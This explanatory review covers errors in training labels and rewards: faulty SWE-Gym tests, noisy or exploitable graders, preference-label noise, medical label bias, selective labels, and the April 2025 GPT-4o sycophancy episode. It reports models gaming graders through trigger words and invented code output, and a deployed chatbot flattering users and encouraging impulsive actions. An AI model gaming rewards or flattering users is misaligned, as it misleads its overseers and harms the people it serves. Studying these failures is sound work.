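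The researchers obtained judgements on 2,001 tasks, and 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. In about half of these, the test required behaviour that the issue didn't ask for. Others required an unstated function name, exact text or an arbitrary design choice. In one task from pandas, a data analysis library, the issue asked the developers to phase out a way of reading JSON text but didn't give wording for the warning. The hidden test required the developers' own sentence word for word. All eight patches in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence passed. Four of the other six failed only that test.

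Before training, the base model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted each task eight times. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those it never solved had a faulty test of this kind, compared with 20% of those it solved sometimes. A pass rate of zero here more often meant that the reward was wrong, although developers usually take it to mean that a task is too hard. Repairs support this reading. One issue, from the project moto, left out the text of an error message that the test required. After the researchers added it, the model's passes rose from zero to seven out of eight. Across 154 repaired tasks, passes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight, while unchanged tasks showed no rise when the model tried them again.

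Language models made these judgements, so two of the researchers checked 45 flagged assertions without knowing the verdicts. Both found 33 of them unfair, including all eight from never-solved tasks but only 25 of the 37 from tasks the model solved sometimes. The 74% for never-solved tasks is therefore more certain than the 20% for tasks solved sometimes. If a task counts as faulty only when both language models flagged it, the figures are 68% and 13%. An earlier project in which people labelled the same collection gives 61% and 21%. The exact rates are uncertain, but faulty tests are clearly far more common in never-solved tasks.

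The audit also looked for wrong patches among 1,854 different patches that had passed the tests. It counted a patch as wrong only if both language models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong, and the share was between 19% and 36% at every level of difficulty. The true share is probably higher, because the rule misses incomplete fixes and the models' judgments left another 37.3% unresolved.

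*Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports a similar audit of 17,861 tasks from three other collections. On 5,351 of them, a plausible but wrong patch earned the full reward, and on 1,233 (7%), the tests required behaviour that the issue never mentions. That 7% is far below SWE-Gym's 55%, but the two audits are hard to compare because the model used for *Arctic-SWE* checked for unstated requirements only when it had found no earlier fault. It would therefore have missed unstated requirements in tasks with both problems.

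### Why a pass-rate filter keeps the harmful errors

A common way to clean such a collection is to drop every task that the model never solves. In the sample of 512 tasks, 142 had tests that reject correct fixes, and this filter would remove 57 of them (40%). But nearly all the groups from those 57 tasks consist of eight zero rewards, and only groups with unequal rewards change the model. In Zhang and colleagues' training runs, those tasks supplied 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of the groups with unequal rewards.

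The other 85 faulty tasks supplied 19.5% of the groups with unequal rewards, and the filter keeps all of those groups. The model sometimes solves these tasks, so they look like ideal training material. To see how often their tests misjudged patches, the researchers disabled the faulty assertions in 20 of the tasks and reran the tests on patches that had received no reward. About 30% of those patches then passed.

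The researchers trained the model with GRPO on four sets of 512 tasks, three times per set, and tested it on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The original and audited sets had the same size and nearly the same difficulty. In the filtered set, other tasks replaced the never-solved ones.

| Training set | Solved on SWE-bench Verified | Solved on SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
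| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, filtered by pass rate | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks led to scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than training on the original tasks. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired issue, so most of the gain came from replacing faulty tasks with sound ones. Part of the gain may have come from having fewer misleading groups, but the audited set also contained hard tasks whose reward the model could earn, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. On a separate set of development tasks, models trained on the original data reached 52.5% after 30 of the 80 training steps and then fell to 48.0%, while models trained on the audited data ended at 53.0%.

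Three runs of one fairly small model are limited evidence. The results of individual runs overlap on each benchmark, although every audited run beats every original run on the average of the two benchmarks. Other audits have also found faulty tests in the benchmarks themselves. The comparison with the filter is weaker still, because one of the three filtered runs did unusually badly on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set would be slightly ahead of the original set but still behind the audited one.

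The last row of the table shows the effect of adding tests to catch wrong patches that pass. The researchers turned the scripts that had exposed such patches into 493 new tests, covering 143 of the 512 tasks. With these tests, the average reward on those tasks during training was about 13 points lower. But the reward fell by about as much when the researchers applied the tests to patches from models trained without them, so the models trained with the tests had hardly learned to avoid the errors. Their benchmark scores changed by -0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

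This result doesn't show that wrong accepted patches are harmless. The new tests caught only a quarter of them, and about half were on tasks that had no new tests. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so a model that wrote fewer of them might not score higher. *Arctic-SWE* reports a gain from stronger tests on 4,889 tasks, but with only one run per setting.

### Random errors in the grader

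Rad and colleagues worked out what GRPO does when a grader errs at random. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$. The average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The tests for the eight patches accept half of the correct patches and none of the wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.5 and the gap should be $0.5/0.433$, or about 1.15. The four correct patches do average +0.58 and the four wrong ones -0.58, so even these faulty tests move the model towards correct patches on average.

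In the simplest version of the theory, the share $p$ of wrong answers changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out, and errors only make this take longer. At $J = 0.5$ training needs roughly twice as many steps. At zero the model drifts without improving, and below zero it gets steadily worse.

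The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly flipping some of the grader's verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training and 20.8% after training with correct verdicts. It solved 18.6% after training at $J = 0.7$, 13.4% at $J = 0$, and only 0.16% at $J = -0.1$. The type of error also mattered. At $J = 0.3$, the model solved 16.0% when the grader rejected 70% of correct programs and 14.6% when it accepted 70% of wrong ones.

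The theory predicts that a noisy run with positive $J$ eventually catches up with a clean one, but the experiment stopped after two passes through the data, before any noisy run had caught up. Training also commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and in that case the theory predicts that random errors lower the final accuracy. Models also differ in how much noise they can tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with flips on 30%, where $J$ is still positive at 0.4.

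### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real graders rarely err at random. A program that checks mathematics answers tends to reject the same unusual notation every time, and a language model used as a judge may consistently wrongly reward the same phrase. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors like these to a grader for sums of decimal numbers and used it to train two models.

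| Error in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B, correct answers | OLMo3-7B, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a certain formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
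| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the grader consistently rejected correct answers of a certain kind, it did little harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused the rejections. For example, when it rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese. Consistently accepting wrong answers was much worse, because once a model can earn the reward every time without doing the sum correctly, every answer in a group gets the same reward and learning stops.

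The two words had such different effects because of the habits that came with them. A model that opens with "Certainly" can still do the sum properly, but with "python", the models wrote code they could not run and then invented its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the "conditional advantage", the average advantage a correct grader would give to answers containing the trigger. A common trigger leads to collapse if its conditional advantage is negative and to a plateau if it is positive. Rare triggers with a negative value tend to disappear before the model can exploit them.

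The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the damage. When the researchers made the grader accept close answers only above or only below the correct one, it made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse because the model learned to aim too high or too low. Using a correct grader on one step in ten prevented most of the plateau, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

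Removing consistent rejections improved the model in SWE-Gym, which seems to contradict the finding that they do little harm. The results probably differ because a model can learn to avoid one bracket everywhere, whereas each SWE-Gym task requires its own unstated name or sentence, so what the model learns from one task doesn't help it with the next. The same may be true of wrong patches that pass. Throughout training, the added tests rejected about 19% of the passing patches on the tasks they covered, so the models apparently never found a general trick for getting wrong patches to pass.

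Other graders can be fooled by tricks that work across many questions. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve any answer that opened the way reasoning typically does. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Programs that check mathematics answers usually make the opposite error and reject correct answers. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) therefore proposes having a small language model recheck rejected answers. In tests with real graders, this recheck and a correction for the remaining errors added 1.2 to 2.8 points.

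### Random rewards that raise scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gain from random rewards is surprising because $J$ is zero when a coin toss decides every reward, so the model should not improve. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse.

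Shao and colleagues trace the gain to the Qwen model's existing tendency to write out its reasoning as Python code, without running it. The model was right 61% of the time when it did this and 28% when it didn't. GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of an output. The researchers argue that this limit has a lopsided effect that strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards carry no information. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%.

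*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model had seen the test before. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete the text of more than half of them. On newly made arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady improvement.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, doubt that either explanation is complete, because they saw gains from random rewards on newly made problems too. They took two versions of an OLMo model, saved at slightly different points in its original training, and trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later version gained more on average, and its best run went from 13.5% to 80%, while the earlier one never got past 14%. Average gains were at most 13.7 points, so large gains depend on luck and random rewards are not a reliable training method.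 A model trained on meaningless strings of text improved only if the prompt also included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

The cause is still in dispute, but a higher score after training is weak evidence that the rewards were right. A fairer test compares two sets of rewards on the same starting model, as Zhang and colleagues did, and preferably on several model families.

### Errors in human preference labels

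For tasks without a test or a stored solution, the grader is often a reward model trained on people's choices between two answers. The usual method gives each answer a score $s$ and sets the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ at

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a - s_b)}}$$

Random errors affect this probability the same way they affected the mole labels. If 90% of people prefer $a$ and a fifth of the labels are swapped, the share that appears to prefer $a$ is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1$, or 74%. The reward model still ranks $a$ first, so a test of its rankings would not reveal the errors. But the difference between the two scores falls by more than half, from 2.2 to about 1.05.

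*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measures how wrong labels affect reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences published by Anthropic. Swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered a small reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by less than one percentage point. Swapping about 16% halved the average difference between the two answers' scores; for a larger model, this took 33%. The choice of labels mattered more than the number. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the reward model, while swapping the 30% with the clearest difference left it largely intact. This is a problem because annotators are most likely to mislabel close pairs.

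To see the effect on a language model's output, Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to the same prompt. When he swapped more labels, the chosen answers got worse, as scored by a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, they were no better than randomly chosen answers. Yet every reward model gave its chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress and could have missed the failure. The experiment tested selection among finished answers rather than training, and the original labels also contain errors.

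Wu also asked 50 people to choose between pairs of answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. People failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and many defended the answer they had rejected. This suggests that asking annotators to justify their labels is a poor way to find mistakes. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, since the swap came after the choice.

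Estimates of how many preference labels are wrong vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% are wrong in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another large collection, but under 4% in two others. Labels that were 48% wrong would be hardly better than coin tosses, so figures this high probably count many differences of taste as errors. Some errors have a simpler cause, such as a scoring bug that Wu mentions in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only by reading the data months after the dataset's release.

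Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 automatic methods for cleaning preference data. They trained Llama3-8B directly on the cleaned preferences and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The best method removed a preference pair when most of six existing reward models disagreed with its label. It raised the average score on all four datasets, for example from 6.0 to 7.3 on Anthropic's data. These scores may slightly overstate the method's benefit, since reward models did both the cleaning and the scoring.

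Many of the other methods produced a worse model than no cleaning, including eight of the 13 on the HelpSteer2 dataset. Removing suspect pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. When a method flags a correct label by mistake, removing the pair loses one good example, but reversing the label adds an error. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, the six-model vote raised the score from 6.3 to 8.5 when it removed pairs and lowered it to 3.2 when it reversed their labels.

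People with good tools may do better than either people or models alone. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models guided by human annotators matched trusted labels more often than unaided annotators did, especially on questions with factual answers.

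## Why failures stay hidden after release

A model that has learned from wrong labels or rewards still has to pass tests before release, and its developers usually track a few performance measures afterwards. Faults get past these checks for several reasons, and more than one often applies to the same model.

### Test labels with the same error

Developers often label one pool of data and randomly set part of it aside for testing, so a systematic label error in the pool ends up in both the training data and the test set. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photographs of skin, 50 of which show melanomas under a fingernail that annotators labelled harmless, as they did in the training data. A model that has learned this error matches every label and scores 100%, while a model that diagnoses all 1,000 patients correctly scores 95% because its answers differ from the 50 wrong labels.

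Real models also make other mistakes. If the first model gets 60 of the remaining 950 photographs wrong and the second gets 20 wrong, the test scores them at 94% and 93%, but their true accuracies are 89% and 98%. A team that trusts the test would release the worse model. A larger test set from the same pool would not help, because 10,000 photographs would include about 500 with the wrong label. If the team corrected only the training labels, the retrained model's test score would probably fall, and the team might undo the correction.

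Random errors in test labels do less harm. If annotators flipped 5% of the labels in a two-class test at random, a perfect model would again score about 95%, and a worse model would on average score lower. The test would understate the accuracy of both models but still rank the better one higher.

MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays labeled "normal" or "abnormal", has a systematic labeling error. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) compared the labels with a radiologist's review of the images. Only 60% of the cases with degenerative joint disease were labeled "abnormal", compared with 92% of the fractures. If the test labels have the same error, a model that correctly flags every case of degenerative joint disease will be scored as wrong on two in five of them.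 The researchers suspect that radiologists often omit findings they consider unimportant from their reports. They doubt that this particular error would hurt patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent, but the same omissions would do more harm with an urgent disease.

### A proxy label that tests well

A test can also have accurate labels for the wrong quantity. The best-known case is an algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for "care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one such algorithm's scores from a large academic hospital, along with its inputs and the patients' later health records. They compared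 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

The algorithm takes a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, and predicts how much the patient's care will cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Recorded diagnoses are an imperfect measure of health, since doctors can't record an illness they never see, but the laboratory results also showed worse health among Black patients. At equal scores, they had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure and worse kidney function than White patients.

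The failure came from the label, which was the cost of care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. A model that predicts cost accurately therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are.

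Checking the algorithm's scores against patients' later costs would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and the two groups' costs were also close at the top of the score range. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. That evaluation used the same proxy label as the training data, so a more accurate cost model would have scored better without being any fairer.

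To measure the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table shows which patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients among the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
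| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models look usable by the usual standards of prediction, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The study's most quoted figure is a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which isn't available to a model in advance, so the table is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

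Doctors made the final decision on many enrolments but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score level. If the doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each level, the share would have been 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

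The industry has been slow to act on that experimental result. Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that developers were still selling cost predictions as measures of "health risk". A federal rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, now forbids discrimination through such tools and requires health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify those whose input variables measure race, sex or age, among other things. The cost algorithm had no race input, so a search for such variables could easily miss it, although the general ban would still apply. A court struck down the wider regulation's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, and HHS, the US health department, announced in June 2026 that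 it would keep enforcing the protections against racial discrimination.

With a proxy label, more input data can also improve the test score while making the model worse at its real task. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, explain this with a model that predicts arrests in place of crimes. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences and is less likely to offend again, because police there catch a larger share of offences. The same person is still more likely to be arrested again.

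In the researchers' simulations, adding the neighbourhood to a model's inputs always reduced its error in predicting arrests, but it increased the error in predicting crimes whenever the neighbourhood had little influence on whether people offended. More generally, an input can make predictions worse if, among people who are alike in the other inputs, it is associated with higher values of the proxy (here, arrests) but lower values of the true outcome (crimes), or the reverse. A developer who has only arrest data can't check for this, and the model would score better on every available test with the neighbourhood included.

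### Averages over unlike cases

Even when the label is right and measures the right thing, a single score can hide a group of cases on which the model does badly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification when the group has no label of its own. Their main example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. It can be fatal if untreated, and the usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray.

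The researchers examined a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 findings. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. He then marked every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. The comparison uses AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

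| Pneumothorax cases in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The overall figure closely matched earlier published results for this type of model. But 80% of the positive cases had a drain, so a model could have found that share of cases while missing every pneumothorax without one. The model had probably learned to detect the drain. A drain is a sign that a doctor has already found the problem, so the hospital patients who need the model most are those without one.

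The same paper reports a milder case in a hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. The model found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total. Missing one subtle fracture in ten might be acceptable for some uses, but the hospital would need to know about it.

Teams commonly look for groups on which a model performs poorly by comparing its results for men and women, or for old and young patients. This works only for recorded attributes (*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, 2026). It can also point to the wrong cause. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traces much of this gap to chest drains, which are not equally common among male and female patients in the data. When the researchers balanced the data for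 drains, the difference between the sexes was no longer significant.

Newer models have similar faults. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, asked five open models 6,048 yes-or-no questions about seven findings on chest X-rays. Two models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces. They often described the signs of a collapsed lung in fluent medical language and then stated that these were absent. The labels in this first dataset, ChestX-ray14, come from radiology reports, and many of its positive X-rays show chest drains, so the researchers repeated the test on a dataset in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax by hand. Both models again detected none of 432 pneumothoraces.

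These two models are weaker evidence for hidden failure than the paper's title suggests. Half of the questions had the answer "yes", so overall accuracies of 53% and 52% already showed that something was badly wrong. On ordinary hospital data, overall accuracy might not have revealed the problem. If 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, a model that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time. MedGemma, the most accurate of the five at 70%, is a better example of hidden failure. It found 95% of the cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) but wrongly reported it in 68% of patients without it, and it found only 38% of the pneumothoraces.

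Errors in opposite directions can cancel out completely in an average. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, looked for this in synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of real patient data. They converted the cost algorithm's score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, then grouped patients with similar medical histories. Across all patients, the average prediction was 1.35 conditions and the actual average was 1.36.

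But the prediction was wrong in all five main groups. It was 0.78 conditions too low for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, who made up a third of the records, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too high in the four healthier groups. A second grouping isolated the 3% of records with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease. For these patients, the prediction was 4.3 conditions, but the actual number was 7.7.

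The grouping also helps explain the racial gap. About 49% of Black patients' records fell into the high-blood-pressure group, compared with 33% of White patients', so an error that affected everyone in this group affected Black patients more often. Within the group, the score also underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions relative to White patients'. A model trained to predict chronic conditions directly had no detectable error in any group. Modenesi and colleagues also found that a model trained on costs overestimated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, an error that a check for race alone would miss. The records are synthetic, so the exact figures may not hold for the original patients.

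### Outcomes recorded only for selected cases

Comparing the model's outputs with the right outcomes for the right groups would have revealed each of the failures described so far. Sometimes those outcomes are unavailable because the model's decisions determine which ones get recorded. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients with chest pain get a scan of the heart's arteries. The scan is always right, and patients the model rejects go home without one. Of 500 men and 500 women, 50 in each group have a blocked artery.

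| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the model sends for a scan | 150 | 50 |
| Blocked arteries the scans find | 45 | 15 |
| Share of scans that find one | 30% | 30% |
| Blocked arteries among patients sent home | 5 | 35 |
| Share of all blocked arteries found | 90% | 30% |

The model misses 35 of the 50 women with blocked arteries, but the hospital can see only the first three rows. In those rows, the model appears to work equally well for both sexes, since 30% of the scans in each group show a blockage. The model selected every patient with a confirmed blockage, so its detection rate in the records is 100%. Some of the women it missed will later have a heart attack, but perhaps go to another hospital, and nobody may connect the two visits.

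Retraining on these records can make the fault worse. If the hospital counts everyone without a scan as healthy, the records would show blocked arteries in 9% of the men and 3% of the women, although the true rate is 10% in both. The next model would learn that women are at low risk and would probably send even fewer of them for a scan. Training only on the scanned patients would avoid this mistake, but they are an unusual group, so the model may do badly on everyone else.

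*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts that medical statisticians have studied the problem as "verification bias" since at least the 1980s. It also occurs when people make the selection. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where courts use models to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new crime if released. The outcome is missing for defendants who stay in jail, because they have no chance to do either. In child welfare, *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are known only for reports that the agency decided to investigate.

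A common statistical remedy is to give more weight to cases that resemble the missing ones. If the hospital scans only one in ten women of a certain type, each woman scanned can count as ten. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states two conditions for this kind of estimate. Every type of case must have some chance of being selected, and selection must not depend on anything missing from the data. A model with a fixed threshold breaks the first condition because it never selects certain types, so there are no scans of them to weight. A judge who reacts to a defendant's manner in court breaks the second. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-maker saw.

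Some researchers propose using expert judgement to fill in some of the missing labels. If experienced caseworkers would almost always dismiss a certain kind of report, the developer can treat their agreement as its label. This helps if the caseworkers are right, but if they share a prejudice, the labels will reflect it. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a related method in a simulated child-maltreatment hotline, where the researchers knew every outcome. Models that learned from outcomes did worse when those outcomes existed only for investigated reports. The method that added expert agreement did best in every case except one that the researchers had designed to make it fail.

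The hospital could look for hidden failures directly by scanning some of the patients the model would send home. This costs money and exposes some people to a scan they probably don't need, so a hospital has little reason to do it while its records look good.

### Users who like the fault

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in a way that made it sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of honesty. The update passed its tests partly because many users liked this behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

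OpenAI trains such updates with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

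An example with invented numbers shows how adding users' ratings to the reward can make training favour flattery, even when the main reward is unchanged and has more weight. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. With the main reward alone, the honest answer scores higher. If the main reward counts for 60% of the total and the ratings for 40%, the honest answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72.

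Before launch, OpenAI ran the update through its standard tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI researchers were working on related problems.

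The A/B test had the same weakness as the fingernail test set. Users' approval was part of both the reward and the test, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. An independent measure, such as a specialist's rating of whether the advice was sound, might have given a different result.

OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, came closest to finding the fault. Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI put its positive measurements ahead of these impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

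The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from early usage and feedback, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The case is good evidence that a fault can pass every formal test, but it provides little evidence of how long such faults last. Anyone who reads the answers can easily notice flattery, whereas a patient whose risk score is too low sees nothing unusual. The cost algorithm's bias went unreported until outside researchers obtained the data.

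OpenAI's explanation of the cause is less certain than its timeline. The company calls its findings an early assessment, and it has not published an experiment that removes the thumbs-up reward while keeping the other changes. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from the same week, gives a more general cause, too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations worsened sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

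After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good, and to giving more weight to testers' impressions. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it recurs, but testers may again be able to report only a vague feeling that something is wrong when a model has a kind of fault that nobody has named yet.

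## How experts review labels and what a correction is worth

Experts often disagree about which labels are wrong, so a review needs a procedure for turning several opinions into one decision. A good procedure also includes correcting the labelling rule that caused an error, because one unclear rule can produce thousands of wrong labels.

### From a pilot to a new guideline

For *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling* (2021), Freeman, Hammel and colleagues interviewed 12 people at Google Health who developed AI for ophthalmology, radiology, pathology and dermatology. The interviewees' teams usually began with a pilot in which a few clinicians labelled the same cases separately. Labelling separately matters because someone who sees a colleague's answer may adopt it, and then their agreement reveals little.

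One dermatology team set a target for agreement among clinicians, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If a pilot fell short, the team asked the clinicians how they had read the question in the cases with the most disagreement. It then revised the guideline and ran another pilot of the same size. A larger group started on the full dataset only after a pilot reached the target.

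A pilot can reveal when experts interpret a question differently. One pathology team discovered only after collecting its labels that half of its experts had read a question one way and half the other. The manager considered at least half of the dataset useless.

The revisions are often small. One team had offered only "present" and "absent" as answers, but its doctors were uncomfortable choosing between the two from a single image, so the team added intermediate options. A radiology specialist recommended asking whether a disease "can be ruled out" if the aim is to miss as few cases as possible. Doctors assessing glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, had to answer 11 questions about visible features before rating the overall risk.

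Even with a clear guideline, experts disagree on some labels, and they settle these disputes by adjudication. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a test of AI on the records of blood cancer patients, one senior haematologist decided every question on which two annotators had disagreed. The haematologist also recorded whether each disagreement would have affected a clinical decision, which helps a team see which disputes deserve a new rule. Other teams take a majority vote or discuss each case until everyone agrees.

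It is often unclear how many people labeled a published dataset. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) covers 167 datasets used to evaluate AI devices for eye images. One person graded the images in 29 of them, two people in 43, and three or more in 41. For the other 54, the developers did not specify the number.

The last step is relabelling, since a new rule doesn't change existing labels. The team has to find every label the rule governs, in the test set as well as the training set. This is much easier if the team has recorded which version of the guideline each annotator used.

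### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who look for a rare disease will agree on most cases even if they guess, because both will usually answer "healthy". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

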